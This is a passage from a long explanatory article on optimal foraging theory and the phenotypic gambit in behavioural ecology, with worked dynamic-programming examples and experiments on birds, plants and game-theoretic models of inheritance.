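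The order of an animal's choices could help decide between these explanations. Under the budget rule, a forager that gambles and loses needs food more than before, so it should gamble again, while one that wins may have enough food to play safe. Learning makes the opposite pattern more likely, because a win makes the variable option look good. Rats, monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after winning and abandon it after losing, which Houston and Rosenström count as evidence against the budget rule. Most experimenters average each animal's choices and so lose the information about their order.

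### Pea plants

In 2016, Efrat Dener, Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested the idea on pea plants, which have no brain. They divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and the other with a variable supply of the same average concentration. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce on average, and more in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful.

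Most animal experiments failed to find this complete switch. To work out the plants' best strategy, the experimenters had grown other peas at various constant nutrient levels and measured their performance. The curve was S-shaped, steepening at low concentrations and flattening at high ones, so Jensen's inequality seemed to predict risk-taking in poor soil and risk avoidance in rich soil.

Houston and Rosenström accept that the plants responded to variability but reject the claim that they responded optimally. The budget rule assumes that only the total amount of food matters. For a growing plant the order matters too, because a seedling that gets rich soil early grows more roots, which help it exploit later supplies. Two plants with the same total supply can therefore end up very different, and a curve measured under constant conditions does not show how well a plant would do under changing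 ones. Dener and his co-workers were also cautious about whether the response had evolved to deal with risk. Without a valid model of the best policy for a growing plant, the experiment cannot show that peas follow that policy.

### Reproductive value

An animal with more food than it needs to survive until morning may be able to breed, which adds a second step to the value curve. In the twin-threshold model, an animal might need 8 units of food to survive and 12 to breed as well. Survival alone might be worth 5, and survival with breeding 7. The table compares three food sources that each supply 10 units on average.

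| Source | Possible intake | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 5 |
| Moderately variable | 8 or 12 | (5 + 7)/2 = 6 |
| Highly variable | 4 or 16 | (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 |

The animal does best with moderate variability, which gives it a chance to breed without endangering its survival. In an experiment published in 1999, rufous hummingbirds preferred an intermediate level of variability, and the model offers an explanation. But researchers applied the model to the hummingbirds only after seeing the result, so it still needs a test that could refute it.

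The values in the table are reproductive values. An animal's reproductive value is its expected future contribution to the population, given its present state and the time. McNamara and colleagues describe it as a common currency for comparing different actions. Energy and predation risk are measured in different units, so a modeller can compare a rich but dangerous feeding place with a poor but safe one by working out how each choice changes the animal's expected number of descendants. The value of food is the amount it adds to reproductive value, which may be large for a starving bird at dusk and almost zero for a fat one.

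### Working backwards from nightfall

The value of an animal's current state depends on what it will do later, so dynamic programming works backwards from a final time, such as nightfall. The modeller first assigns a value to every state at that time. One step earlier, the best action in each state is the one that leads to the highest average final value. That average becomes the value of the earlier state, and the modeller repeats the calculation for each preceding step.

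Let *V*(*x*, *t*) be the reproductive value of an animal with reserves *x* at time *t*. Suppose that each step uses up *c* units of energy, and that action *a* brings *y* units of food with probability *p*ₐ(*y*), carries a probability *d*ₐ of being killed by a predator, and produces *b*ₐ offspring immediately. Then

V(x, t) = maxₐ [bₐ + (1 − dₐ) Σ pₐ(y) V(x − c + y, t + 1)]

where the sum covers all possible amounts of food, and an animal whose reserves run out has a value of zero. The equation states that an animal's value equals the offspring it produces now plus the value it can expect to have next, if it survives and acts in the best way.

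Suppose a bird has two steps left before nightfall. It needs at least 3 units of reserves at nightfall to survive, each step uses 1 unit, and it dies if its reserves reach 0. There are no predators, and the bird cannot breed yet. Patch A always yields 1 unit of food, so feeding there leaves the bird's reserves unchanged. Patch B yields 3 units or nothing with equal chance, so the bird either gains 2 units or loses 1.

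Only survival matters here, so the value of each state is the bird's chance of surviving the night. At nightfall this is 1 for reserves of 3 or more units and 0 for anything less. With one step left, a bird with 3 units is certain to survive if it chooses A, but has only an even chance of surviving if it chooses B, which would take it to 5 or 2. A bird with 2 units is certain to die if it chooses A and has an even chance if it chooses B. These values are used to calculate those for the step before. With two steps left, a bird with 2 units that chooses B moves either to 4, where survival is certain, or to 1, where it has an even chance if it chooses B again, so its overall chance is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

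The table gives the chance of survival for each choice, assuming the bird makes the best choice afterwards.

| Reserves | Two steps left: A | Two steps left: B | One step left: A | One step left: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bird should play safe when it has 3 units and gamble when it has 2. A rate maximizer would always choose patch B, which yields more food on average (1.5 units against 1), and if it started with 3 units it would die on a quarter of nights for no benefit. Because B has the higher average, choosing it at 2 units would not show that a bird is risk-prone in the strict sense. The choice at 3 units is more informative, because there the bird gives up food on average to be sure of surviving.

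The example also shows how the value of food changes with time. Two steps before nightfall, 2 units give the bird a 75% chance of surviving, but at nightfall the same amount is worthless because the bird will die. Houston and Rosenström point out that the value curve therefore has a sharp step at dusk but a smooth S-shape earlier in the day.

The model can also include predation. Suppose a hawk kills one in ten birds that visit patch B in each step. A bird with 4 units and two steps left is certain to survive if it starts in A but has only a 90% chance if it starts in B, so it is no longer indifferent and should choose A. A bird with 2 units should still risk the hawk and go to B, because its chance of survival there is about 65%, compared with 45% if it waits a step in A.

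### Winter fat and sparrowhawks

Small birds in winter could often carry more fat than they do. Fat protects a bird against a cold night or a day without food, but carrying it takes energy, and a heavier bird may be slower to escape a predator. State-dependent models therefore predict that birds will carry less fat where hawks are common and more where food is unreliable.

Pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks across much of England around 1960, creating a natural experiment. In 1995 Andrew Gosler, Jeremy Greenwood and Christopher Perrins reported that great tits were heavier in winter while the hawks were absent and became lighter after the hawks returned. Wrens, which sparrowhawks seldom catch, showed no such change. This makes milder winters or better food a less likely explanation, although the two species eat different foods and might respond differently to such changes.

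This result supports the idea that great tits balance starvation against predation. The result is a less demanding test of dynamic programming, because a model with no time steps could also predict that birds would be lighter when hawks are present. A harder test would be to predict how a bird's fat changes over the day, or how its choices change after a run of good or bad luck.

Kacelnik and Bateson proposed that, under all models of risk-sensitive foraging, animals should respond only to variation they cannot predict. If short and long delays alternate, for example, an animal that knows the pattern faces no uncertainty. But starlings did not treat predictable and unpredictable delays differently in the way the models require. This result does not decisively refute the models, because regular alternation is probably rare in nature and starlings may have evolved to treat all variation as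 unpredictable.

### The price of realism

State-dependent models explain behaviour that would seem mistaken if animals were simply maximising their average intake. They show why two members of a species should behave differently in the same place, and why one animal should change its behaviour as dusk approaches. Nonacs used the method to show that predators can make it worthwhile to overstay in a patch. The older models of average intake remain useful when an animal is in no immediate danger of starving and all its food is worth about the same to it.

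The extra detail makes the models harder to apply. Charnov's theorem requires a gain curve and a travel time. A dynamic model also requires estimates of how much energy the animal can store, how fast it uses that energy, how often bad weather interrupts feeding, how likely each action is to get it killed, and how valuable its reserves will be at the end. Researchers can measure some of these quantities, but the risk of death from a single feeding decision is usually too small to observe. The models also specify many decisions, with 2,000 in a model that has 20 levels of reserves and 100 time steps.

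Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse the prediction. The budget rule assumes that the animal can starve only at night. If it feeds continuously instead, it starves only when its reserves fall below a lethal limit, and it should always be risk-averse, provided that it gains energy on average. If it can starve either by day or overnight, it should be risk-averse except when it is below the budget line near dusk. Kacelnik and Bateson describe a model that also includes breeding, in which an animal with rising reserves should be risk-averse at first, then risk-prone, then risk-averse again, and finally risk-prone once it has a chance to reproduce.

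An experimenter who finds risk aversion in a hungry animal can therefore find a model that predicts it, so critics can object that adding factors can rescue any optimality model. Kacelnik and Bateson accept that it is almost impossible to know in advance which model suits a species, and they regard this as damaging to the theory. Houston has spent much of his career developing such models, and he and Rosenström agree that many are hard to test. They also reject attempts to reduce the theory to a simple principle, such as taking risks whenever one is far from a goal, because gambling can be the best policy when the goal is close.

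Researchers can limit this freedom by measuring the animal's state and requirements before the experiment and committing to one model. They can also record the whole sequence of choices, as Houston and Rosenström recommend. Two models that predict the same overall preference may predict different choices immediately after a loss.

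## Rules of thumb: how animals carry out near-optimal behaviour

A bird must rely on something simpler than a memorised list of all the decisions that a state-dependent model specifies. Biologists call this a decision rule, a consistent relationship between what an animal senses or remembers and what it does next. A simple decision rule that usually works well is a rule of thumb.

Selection favours a rule according to how well it does across all the situations in which the animal uses it. Suppose one rule yields 98% of the maximum intake on 99 days out of 100 and 60% on the remaining day. Its average is 97.6%, so it beats a rule that yields 95% every day. But an experimenter who happened to recreate the rare day would conclude that the animal forages badly. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, argue that laboratory tests often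 create a similar problem by offering a few unchanging options to animals that evolved where conditions vary.

### Three rules for leaving a patch

An animal that finds food one item at a time cannot directly observe the gain rate that Charnov's theorem depends on, so it has to estimate it from how many items it has caught and how long that took. Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, worked out the best policy for a computer game in which people fished at a series of ponds. Each fish left in a pond had a 0.5% chance of surfacing in any second, and the ponds held 9.7 fish on average. In different versions, the fish were spread almost evenly among the ponds, scattered at random, or clumped, with some ponds very rich and others very poor.

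The table gives the expected number of fish left after 93 seconds of fishing, calculated from these figures.

| Spread of fish | Left if the player caught 1 | Left if the player caught 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost even | 9 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 6 |
| Clumped | 4 | 9 |

If all ponds start with nearly the same number of fish, each catch means one fewer fish left, and the best rule is to leave after a fixed number of catches. If fish are distributed randomly among ponds, the number caught gives no information about the number left, so the player should leave after a fixed time. If fish are clumped, a catch suggests a rich pond, so the player should stay longer. A simple way to do this is to leave once a set time, known as the giving-up time, has passed since the last catch, because each catch restarts the clock.

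In simulations, the best fixed time earned the maximum in random ponds, 95% of it in even ponds and about 90% in clumped ones. The best giving-up time earned 97% in clumped ponds and 88% in even ones. These simple rules lose little in a suitable habitat. Waiting for a certain number of fish was the best policy in even ponds, but it earned only 41% of the maximum in clumped ponds, because the wait can be very long in a poor pond. A giving-up time tuned to even ponds still earned 97% in clumped ones. An animal that does not know how its food is distributed may therefore do better with a rule that works fairly well in every habitat than with one that is optimal in only one.

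The 100 people who played the game stayed much too long. In every version they stayed longer at ponds where they had caught more, which is right only when the fish are clumped. They seemed to respond mostly to the time since their last catch. They played for only 45 minutes, so they may not have had time to learn how the fish were distributed. Some animals do change rules. Hutchinson and his co-workers cite a 1984 experiment by Ydenberg in which great tits left after a fixed number of rewards when food came at regular intervals, and after a giving-up time when it came irregularly.

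A forager that uses a giving-up time must also decide how long to wait. *Interval Timing and Optimal Foraging* (Bateson, 2003) describes experiments by Brunner, Kacelnik and others in which starlings visited patches that delivered up to four items at fixed intervals and then nothing. A bird with a perfect clock should leave as soon as an item fails to arrive. The starlings pecked most when food was due, so they knew the interval, but they waited about 1.5 times the interval before giving up.

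The birds' timing errors explain the extra wait. A forager that cannot time its departures exactly should aim to leave late, in this case to avoid missing an item. Because the errors grow in proportion to the interval, the safety margin should too, and it did over intervals from 0.8 to 25.6 seconds. The same reasoning predicts that birds will wait longer when travel takes more time or energy. Checking this prediction would be a stronger test than explaining a margin already observed.

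### Starlings and the last journey

In a field experiment published in 1984, Kacelnik trained wild starlings to collect mealworms from a feeder for their chicks. The birds took more worms per visit when the feeder was farther from the nest, and roughly as many as the marginal value theorem predicts. But the distance stayed the same throughout a session, so a bird that remembered only its last journey would have behaved the same as one that averaged all its journeys.

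Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990) separated the two possibilities in *Starlings exploiting patches*. Before they could feed, six captive starlings had to "travel" by flying between two perches either 5 or 60 times, with equal probability. They then hopped on another perch to obtain food. Each item took more hops than the last, with one hop for the first item, 7 in total for the first three and 54 in total for the first six. Leaving to travel again restored the patch.

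For a rate maximizer in this set-up, the last journey is irrelevant, because the next one is equally likely to be long or short. Let the bird stay *x*ₛ minutes after a short journey τₛ and *x*ₗ minutes after a long journey τₗ. Its intake rate is

R = [g(xₛ) + g(xₗ)] / (τₛ + τₗ + xₛ + xₗ)

Setting the derivative for each stay to zero gives

g′(xₛ) = g′(xₗ) = R

The gain curve flattens steadily, so each slope occurs at only one length of stay. The bird should therefore ignore how long its last journey took and stay equally long every time.

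All six starlings took more food after a long journey, by between 0.67 and 0.94 items on average, depending on the journeys before it. Journeys before the last one had no detectable effect. To test whether the birds simply had more room in their crops after a long flight, Cuthill's team gave six other starlings the same journeys but let them take up to five items at a constant five hops each. These birds usually took all five, and did so equally often after long and short journeys, which counts against the crop explanation. The result does not show which journeys they remembered, because taking all five was best in either case.

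Basing each stay on the last journey makes sense if similar journeys tend to come in runs, as they might if good feeding places stay near or far for days at a time. In the worked example for the marginal value theorem, if journeys take either 5 or 60 minutes and come at random, the best stay is always 18 minutes. A bird that treated its last journey as typical would stay about 9 minutes after a short one and 22 after a long one. The table gives the intake that three rules would lose when journeys come at random, and when they come in long runs, with the bird spending half its time in runs of short journeys and half in runs of long ones.

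| Rule | Loss if journeys are random | Loss if they come in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average journey | none | 6% |
| Use only the last journey | 7% | almost none |
| Stay midway between the two | 1.5% | 2% |

The compromise is never the best rule, but it does well in both conditions. Starlings seem to do something similar, because their stays changed less than if they had relied on the last journey alone. Cuthill and colleagues did their own calculations for environments that changed at different speeds, and found that some adjustment to the last journey did better overall than pure averaging.

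### What pigeons remember

The starling experiment could not show whether the birds also used their longer-term experience, because every journey came from the same mixture and the long-run average never changed. In 1993, Todd and Kacelnik tested pigeons with two mixtures of travel times, in experiments that Bateson reviews. Both mixtures included travel times of 1 and 13 seconds, but one had a longer average. In that mixture, the pigeons took more food when the last travel time had been long. They also took more food after a 1- or 13-second travel time in that mixture than after the same travel time in the other. The pigeons were therefore using both their last journey and their longer-term experience.

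The same researchers had found in 1992 that pigeons respond to variability in travel time. With the average held at 95 seconds, the birds took the most food per visit when every journey was the same length and the least when journeys had two very different lengths. The theorem predicts no difference. This could be because a pigeon recalls one past journey at random instead of calculating an average. In the worked example, a bird that recalled 5 minutes half the time and 60 minutes the other half would stay 15 minutes on average, compared with 18 if it used the average journey, because the best stay rises less and less steeply as journeys get longer.

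Short memory also affects diet choice. *How pigeons estimate rates of prey encounter* (1992) reports that pigeons were more likely to accept a poor item the longer they had just searched, as if they judged prey abundance from a few recent encounters. Such a bird would show partial preferences in a test of the diet model, even if the true encounter rate stayed constant.

### Impatient blue jays

In the usual test of delay discounting, an animal chooses between a small meal soon and a larger one later, and many animals take the small meal even when waiting would give them more food in the long run. In 2001, Stephens and Anderson suggested that this apparent impulsiveness comes from a rule that works well for deciding when to leave a food patch. The rule is to choose whatever gives the most food per second up to the next meal and ignore everything after that.

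Suppose a small meal *A*₁ arrives after *t*₁ seconds and a large meal *A*₂ after *t*₂, and that each new trial begins with a wait of τ seconds. When an animal chooses directly between the meals, the short-sighted rule compares *A*₁/*t*₁ with *A*₂/*t*₂. It leaves out τ, although that wait affects the long-run rate of food intake.

In the patch version, the animal receives the small meal first. It can then leave, which brings another small meal after τ + *t*₁ seconds, or stay for the remaining food, *A*₂ − *A*₁, which takes another *t*₂ − *t*₁ seconds. The short-sighted rule is to stay if

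(A₂ − A₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > A₁/(τ + t₁)

This is also the condition for maximizing long-run intake, by the same reasoning as in the marginal value theorem.

For example, if the small meal is 2 pellets after 5 seconds and the large one is 4 pellets after 20 seconds, with 30 seconds between trials, an animal following the rule in the straight choice prefers the small meal (0.4 pellets per second against 0.2). Always choosing it earns the animal nearly 30% less than always choosing the large one, because it gets 2 pellets every 35 seconds instead of 4 every 50. In the patch version, staying brings 2 pellets in 15 seconds and leaving brings 2 in 35, so an animal following the same rule stays and earns the maximum.

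Stephens and Anderson tested captive blue jays in both situations. The birds were short-sighted in the straight choice but came close to maximizing long-run intake in the patch task. This is good evidence that how an experimenter presents a problem can determine whether an animal looks impulsive, but weaker evidence that the jays used a single rule, because the tasks differ in other ways. In the patch task, for instance, the bird has just eaten in the place where it must decide whether to stay, and it may repeat what has just worked. A follow-up experiment on blue jays, *Choice and Context: Testing a Simple Short-Term Choice Rule* (2003), tested the single-rule hypothesis directly and did not support it.

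### The behavioural gambit

A modeller who expects the jays to maximize intake in both tasks assumes that they have some mechanism that can produce the best behaviour in each. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named this assumption the "behavioral gambit" in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*. Standard optimality models ignore learning and other psychological mechanisms, and so assume that these don't prevent animals from behaving optimally.

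The phenotypic gambit, unlike the behavioural gambit, is the assumption that the genetic system does not prevent the best traits from evolving. Either gambit can fail while the other holds. Suppose that genes do not limit how starlings' memory can evolve, and that selection has produced the memory rule that works best across all their natural habitats. The phenotypic gambit then holds, but the behavioural gambit fails because the birds will still make mistakes in an experiment where journeys vary at random. The phenotypic gambit could fail on its own for a trait that involves no learning, such as bone length, if the genes that would improve it also did harm elsewhere.

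Even an excellent learning mechanism can make an animal look inefficient. Eliassen (2009) points out that a forager sampling patches to learn about its habitat spends more time travelling and may leave a good patch too soon. These losses are greater when patches are far apart or vary greatly in quality. This sampling would look like error in a model that assumes the forager already knows its habitat.

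### Evolving the rules

McNamara and Houston respond to this problem by modelling how decision rules evolve. Their review with Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues recommends starting with a puzzling habit and looking for the simplest realistic environment in which selection would favour a rule that produces it. The review emphasizes that conditions vary and tend to persist for a while, two features that most simple models leave out.

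Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they learned about when hungry to another that is equally profitable, and sometimes to a better one. In evolutionary simulations, this bias can be beneficial if the environment changes slowly between rich and poor periods that animals cannot observe directly. Hunger is then a sign of a poor period. If different foods are best in rich and poor periods, an animal that learns more strongly when hungry will tend to choose correctly when food is scarce and mistakes are most dangerous. In the laboratory, the same rule produces a mistake because the experimenter controls the animal's hunger, so hunger is no longer a sign of a poor period.

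Other researchers model the mechanism in more detail. Giske (2013) describes a simulation in which fish have an emotion system. Predators, light or a lack of companions can trigger fear, which changes the fish's behaviour. Dynamic programming becomes impractical in very complex environments, so Frankenhuis (2019) recommends reinforcement learning, a set of methods for finding good behaviour through trial and error. These methods can also identify simple rules that perform well.

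Critics' objection to state-dependent models applies here too, because a modeller who can choose both the environment and the available rules can probably make almost any habit look adaptive. Cuthill and colleagues recognized this problem with their own suggestion that starlings evolved to expect runs of similar journeys. They called the idea plausible but hard to test in such a general form, except by showing that journeys in the wild do come in runs.

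According to the review, an adaptive explanation may be only one of several, and models are needed to predict where a bias should be strongest. It predicts that many biases will be stronger in animals that eat clumped, short-lived foods, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazers. One such bias is the contrast effect, in which an animal responds less to a reward after experiencing a better one. Researchers have found this effect in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and several mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The bees fit the prediction, but differences in ancestry could explain much of the variation between species.

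Experiments that change how quickly conditions vary, either during an animal's life or over many generations of fruit flies, could be a better test. Cuthill's team proposed using lights to signal the length of future journeys to starlings. If the birds use the last journey as a guide only because it usually predicts the next, they should learn to use a reliable light instead. Continuing to use the last journey would suggest a limit on what they can learn.

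## The phenotypic gambit: leaving the genetics out

Optimality models don't usually specify how many genes affect a decision rule or a clutch size, or what happens when parents with different versions of those genes breed. Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984 and set out what modellers assume when they leave these details out.

### What Grafen proposed

Grafen proposed studying a trait as if the simplest possible genetic system controlled it. The imaginary organism is haploid, with one copy of each gene, whereas most animals are diploid and carry two, one from each parent. A single gene determines its strategy and sits at one place, or locus, on a chromosome. Each strategy has its own version of that gene, called an allele, and the payoff is the number of offspring that carriers of the allele leave. Mutation produces every strategy often enough for each to have a chance to spread.

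If payoffs do not depend on what others do, the best strategy always replaces the others under these conditions. Suppose that carriers of one allele leave 2% more offspring than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 2% per generation, and the allele spreads from one individual in a thousand to 99.9% of the population in about 700 generations. A modeller can therefore predict the outcome of evolution by finding the best strategy.

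Hardly any animal inherits its behaviour in this way, as Grafen recognised. In a chess gambit, a player gives up a pawn for a better position. Behavioural ecologists give up genetic realism so that they can study traits whose genes are unknown, and bet that the real genetics would lead to the same outcome. Springer, Crespi and Swanson (2011), in *Beyond the phenotypic gambit*, write that optimality models assume the mechanism of inheritance does not affect the end point of selection. Gini and Hager (2012), in *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology*, accept that biologists can measure the costs and benefits of behaviour without genetics, but cite cases in which the gambit led to wrong predictions.

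Imperfect inheritance is not much of a threat by itself. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, explain that current models of traits such as size assume that parents pass on their trait value faithfully. If individuals differ only slightly, the population's average value *x*\* then changes in each generation by

Δx\* = (var(x) / w̄) × ∂w/∂x

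where *w* is an individual's fitness, *w̄* is the average fitness, and the derivative measures how much a slightly higher trait value would raise fitness. If offspring inherit only 30% of a parent's difference from the average, the change is 30% as large, but it still stops where the derivative is zero. Weak inheritance delays arrival at the optimum without moving it.

### Observed and genetic correlations

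Researchers who study animal personality often use "phenotypic gambit" for a different assumption. In *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, Brommer and Kluen (2012) define it as the assumption that the observed correlation between two traits reflects the genetic correlation between them. A genetic correlation measures how strongly inherited variation in one trait is associated with inherited variation in the other.

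The observed correlation *r*ₚ mixes the genetic correlation *r*ɢ with an environmental one, *r*ᴇ:

rₚ = h₁h₂rɢ + √((1 − h₁²)(1 − h₂²)) rᴇ

Here *h*₁² and *h*₂² are the heritabilities of the two traits, the shares of their variation that come from inherited differences. For personality traits these are typically about 0.3 or lower. With both at 0.3, the formula becomes

rₚ = 0.3rɢ + 0.7rᴇ

Suppose genes for laying more eggs also shorten life, so that *r*ɢ is −0.5, but well-fed birds both lay more and live longer, so that *r*ᴇ is 0.5. The observed correlation is then −0.15 + 0.35 = 0.20. A biologist would see prolific birds living longer, despite the genetic trade-off. Something similar may explain why birds with naturally large clutches survive better while birds with experimentally enlarged broods survive less well.

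This assumption matters to anyone who infers an evolutionary trade-off from a correlation, because only inherited differences carry over to the next generation. Grafen's phenotypic gambit does not depend on it. A model of clutch size can ignore genes and still predict the right number of eggs without using any observed correlation between traits.

### A best phenotype that does not breed true

Sickle-cell inheritance is the standard example of Grafen's phenotypic gambit failing. People have two copies of a gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with two sickle copies have severe anaemia. Where malaria is common, people with two normal copies often suffer badly from it. Heterozygotes, who have one copy of each, have some protection against malaria without the severe anaemia. Suppose the three genotypes have fitnesses of 0.85 for two normal copies,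 0.1 for two sickle copies and 1 for heterozygotes.

Let *q* be the frequency of the sickle allele and *p* = 1 − *q* that of the normal one. If people mate at random, a normal allele shares a body with another normal allele with probability *p* and with a sickle allele with probability *q*, so its average fitness is 0.85*p* + *q*. The average for a sickle allele is *p* + 0.1*q*. Selection stops changing the frequencies when the two are equal:

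0.85p + q = p + 0.1q

This gives 0.9*q* = 0.15*p*, so *q* is 1/7, or about 14%.

| Genotype | Fitness | Share of people at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal copies | 0.85 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.00 | 24% |
| Two sickle copies | 0.10 | 2% |

A model with one allele for each phenotype predicts that everyone ends up with the protected phenotype. But only 24% of people have it, because on average half the children of two protected parents lack it. Average fitness settles at 0.87, barely above 0.85 in a population with no sickle alleles.

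Defenders of the gambit can reply that such cases are uncommon. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, criticizes the gambit but accepts that heterozygote advantage seems to be rare, and cites a search of the human genome that found no new cases of long-standing heterozygote advantage. Most behaviour also depends on many genes with small effects, so many combinations of alleles can produce the same phenotype. These include combinations in which both copies of every gene match, which breed true. Some theorists add that mutation eventually removes such obstacles.

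### Genes that interact

In the sickle-cell example, selection at least never lowers average fitness. This is true whenever fitness depends on one locus and each genotype's fitness is constant. P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that selection can lower average fitness when fitness depends on two or more loci.

Grafen's imaginary haploid organism can show why if we give it two genes instead of one. One gene has alleles *A* and *a*, and the other has *B* and *b*. One might affect the shape of the bill and the other the choice of food, so that mismatched combinations do badly. *AB* has a fitness of 1.1, *ab* has a fitness of 1, and *Ab* and *aB* each have a fitness of 0.5. The organisms mate at random, and each offspring is equally likely to inherit each gene from either parent. At the start, 30% of the population is *AB* and the rest is *ab*.

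When an *AB* mates with an *ab*, half the young are mismatched. About 70% of *AB* individuals' matings are with *ab*, but only about 30% of *ab* individuals' matings are with *AB*, so the fitter type has a larger share of mismatched offspring. Average fitness falls from 1.03 to 0.91 in one generation and to 0.87 within three. It then recovers to 1.00 as *A* and *B* disappear, leaving everyone *ab*. The population has lost its fittest type and is slightly less fit than when it began, whereas a model without genes would predict a population of *AB* with a fitness of 1.1.

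The gambit requires mutation to keep supplying the best strategy, but even frequent mutation would not make that strategy, *AB*, spread here. A rare *AB* individual nearly always mates with an *ab*, so *AB* parents leave only about half as many *AB* young as there were parents.

The example depends on a heavy penalty for mismatches. When differences in fitness are small compared with the rate at which mating reshuffles genes, average fitness almost always rises. This partly supports the gambit, because many behavioural differences probably have small effects. But a population whose average fitness rises at every step can still end at the lower of two fitness peaks.

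Hammerstein (1996) acknowledges that genetic models may fail to follow the logic of Darwinian fitness even when an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what others do, and that such dependence can only make the problem worse. He still defends studying phenotypes, arguing that evolution can remove genetic constraints over longer periods.

### Traits that share genes

A gene that affects several traits is called pleiotropic. Pleiotropy is one source of genetic correlation between traits. Brommer and Kluen note that selection can also produce one by keeping certain alleles of different genes together. In both cases, selection on one of two correlated traits also changes the other.

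For two traits, the change in the average of the first over one generation is

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

where β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly selection acts directly on each trait, *G*₁₁ is the genetic variance of the first trait, and *G*₁₂ is the genetic covariance between the two. If both variances are 1, the covariance equals the genetic correlation. Let this be 0.9, and suppose selection favours a deeper bill (β₁ = 1) and a smaller body (β₂ = −1). Bill depth then changes by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 per generation, a tenth of what it would be if the traits were uncorrelated.

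If selection instead directly favoured only a deeper bill, body size would still increase by 0.9. A biologist who assumed the larger body was an adaptation would look for a benefit that didn't exist.

Maynard Smith answered the objection from correlated traits in 1978 with evidence from primates. Larger primates tend to have larger teeth, but species of similar size can have different teeth, so the two traits can evolve at least partly independently. The arithmetic partly supports him. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the response to selection to a tenth but doesn't stop it, and if selection continues for long enough, both traits can reach their best values.

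However, the teeth belong to species that have had millions of years to diverge. They show what selection can eventually do, but they are weaker evidence that a particular population has reached its optimum now. If the best bill depth shifts every few decades with the food supply, a population responding at a tenth of the normal speed may never catch up.

Correlations among several traits can also block a change that no single pair would block. Suppose three traits each have a genetic variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of −0.5, as might happen if growth, breeding and defence all draw on the same resources. The variance of their sum is 3 + 6 × (−0.5) = 0. Selection can increase any one of the traits, but it can't increase all three together, because their total has no genetic variation. An optimality modeller would have to know about this limit to include it as a constraint on the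 strategy set.

The number of genes that control a trait may also matter. Gini and Hager describe a model by Malcom in which traits controlled by large gene networks adapt more slowly than traits controlled by small ones, but end up closer to the optimum. If real traits work this way, the gambit should be safest for traits that many genes affect, provided that conditions stay the same long enough for those traits to adapt.

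### Hawks, doves and geese

In games, where an animal's success depends on how common each strategy is, there may be no way to define a hill for gene frequencies to climb, as Grafen (1999) points out in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*. Biologists look for an evolutionarily stable strategy instead, usually without considering genes. Rubin tested whether this method gives the right answer when animals are diploid.

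One of her games is hawk–dove, in which pairs of animals contest a resource. A hawk fights, a dove gives way to a hawk, and two doves share. If the resource is worth 2 units and an injury −4, two hawks get −1 each on average, because each has an even chance of winning or being injured. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 1 each. When the model leaves out genetics, the stable outcome is that animals play hawk half the time on average.

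Suppose that one gene controls the behaviour, with a hawk allele and a dove allele. If heterozygotes behave as hawks half the time and doves the other half, the population still reaches the level of aggression predicted by a model that leaves out the genetics.

Rubin considers heterozygotes that behave in other ways, such as retaliators, which fight hawks but are peaceful towards doves. A retaliator has to react to its opponent, so she also considers a simpler heterozygote, the "goose", whose aggression is always between a hawk's and a dove's. A goose takes the resource from a dove and gives way to a hawk. Two geese either have a mild fight or back down and share. The payoffs above reproduce her results when losing a mild fight reduces the payoff by 2 instead of 4.

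| When two geese meet | Model | Doves | Geese | Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight mildly | Without genes | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| They fight mildly | With genes | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| They share | Without genes | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| They share | With genes | 7% | 39% | 55% |

Doves do no better than geese against any opponent. They do worse than geese when the opponent is a dove, and also when it is a goose if geese share. If each strategy bred true, doves would die out. In the genetic model, they persist because a quarter of the offspring of two geese are doves.

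Rubin concludes that inheritance can change the course of evolution in ways that a model of phenotypes can't predict or explain. The goose results support her, but the errors are modest. When geese fight, the model without genes is wrong by less than 4 percentage points for each type. When they share, a field biologist would have to classify several hundred animals to tell 55% hawks from 50%. It would be easier to notice that a few doves persist, and a biologist relying on the gambit might invent a benefit to explain it. The models also give one gene complete control over aggression, which is unusual for behaviour.

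### Soay sheep and ruffs

Among the wild Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda, dark sheep became rarer over about 20 years. They should have become more common, because they are larger than light sheep, size is heritable, and larger sheep tend to have higher fitness. In 2008 Jake Gratten and colleagues traced the decline to the coat colour gene's position, close to other genetic variants that have opposite effects on size and fitness. Sheep with two dark alleles are large but have lower fitness than sheep with one dark and one light allele, which look the same.

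Gini and Hager cite this as one of their cases against the gambit. The failure is serious because two animals with the same coat colour can differ in expected fitness, and nobody could tell by looking at them. But part of the mistake came from the currency, which was size as a stand-in for fitness. A biologist who had counted the descendants of dark sheep instead might have seen that being dark was not an advantage.

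The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. Independents defend small display territories, satellites display alongside them without defending a territory, and faeders look like females and steal matings. Two research teams reported in 2016 that an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome, controls these differences. Independents have two ordinary copies of the stretch, while satellites and faeders have one ordinary copy and one inverted copy. Embryos with two inverted copies die.

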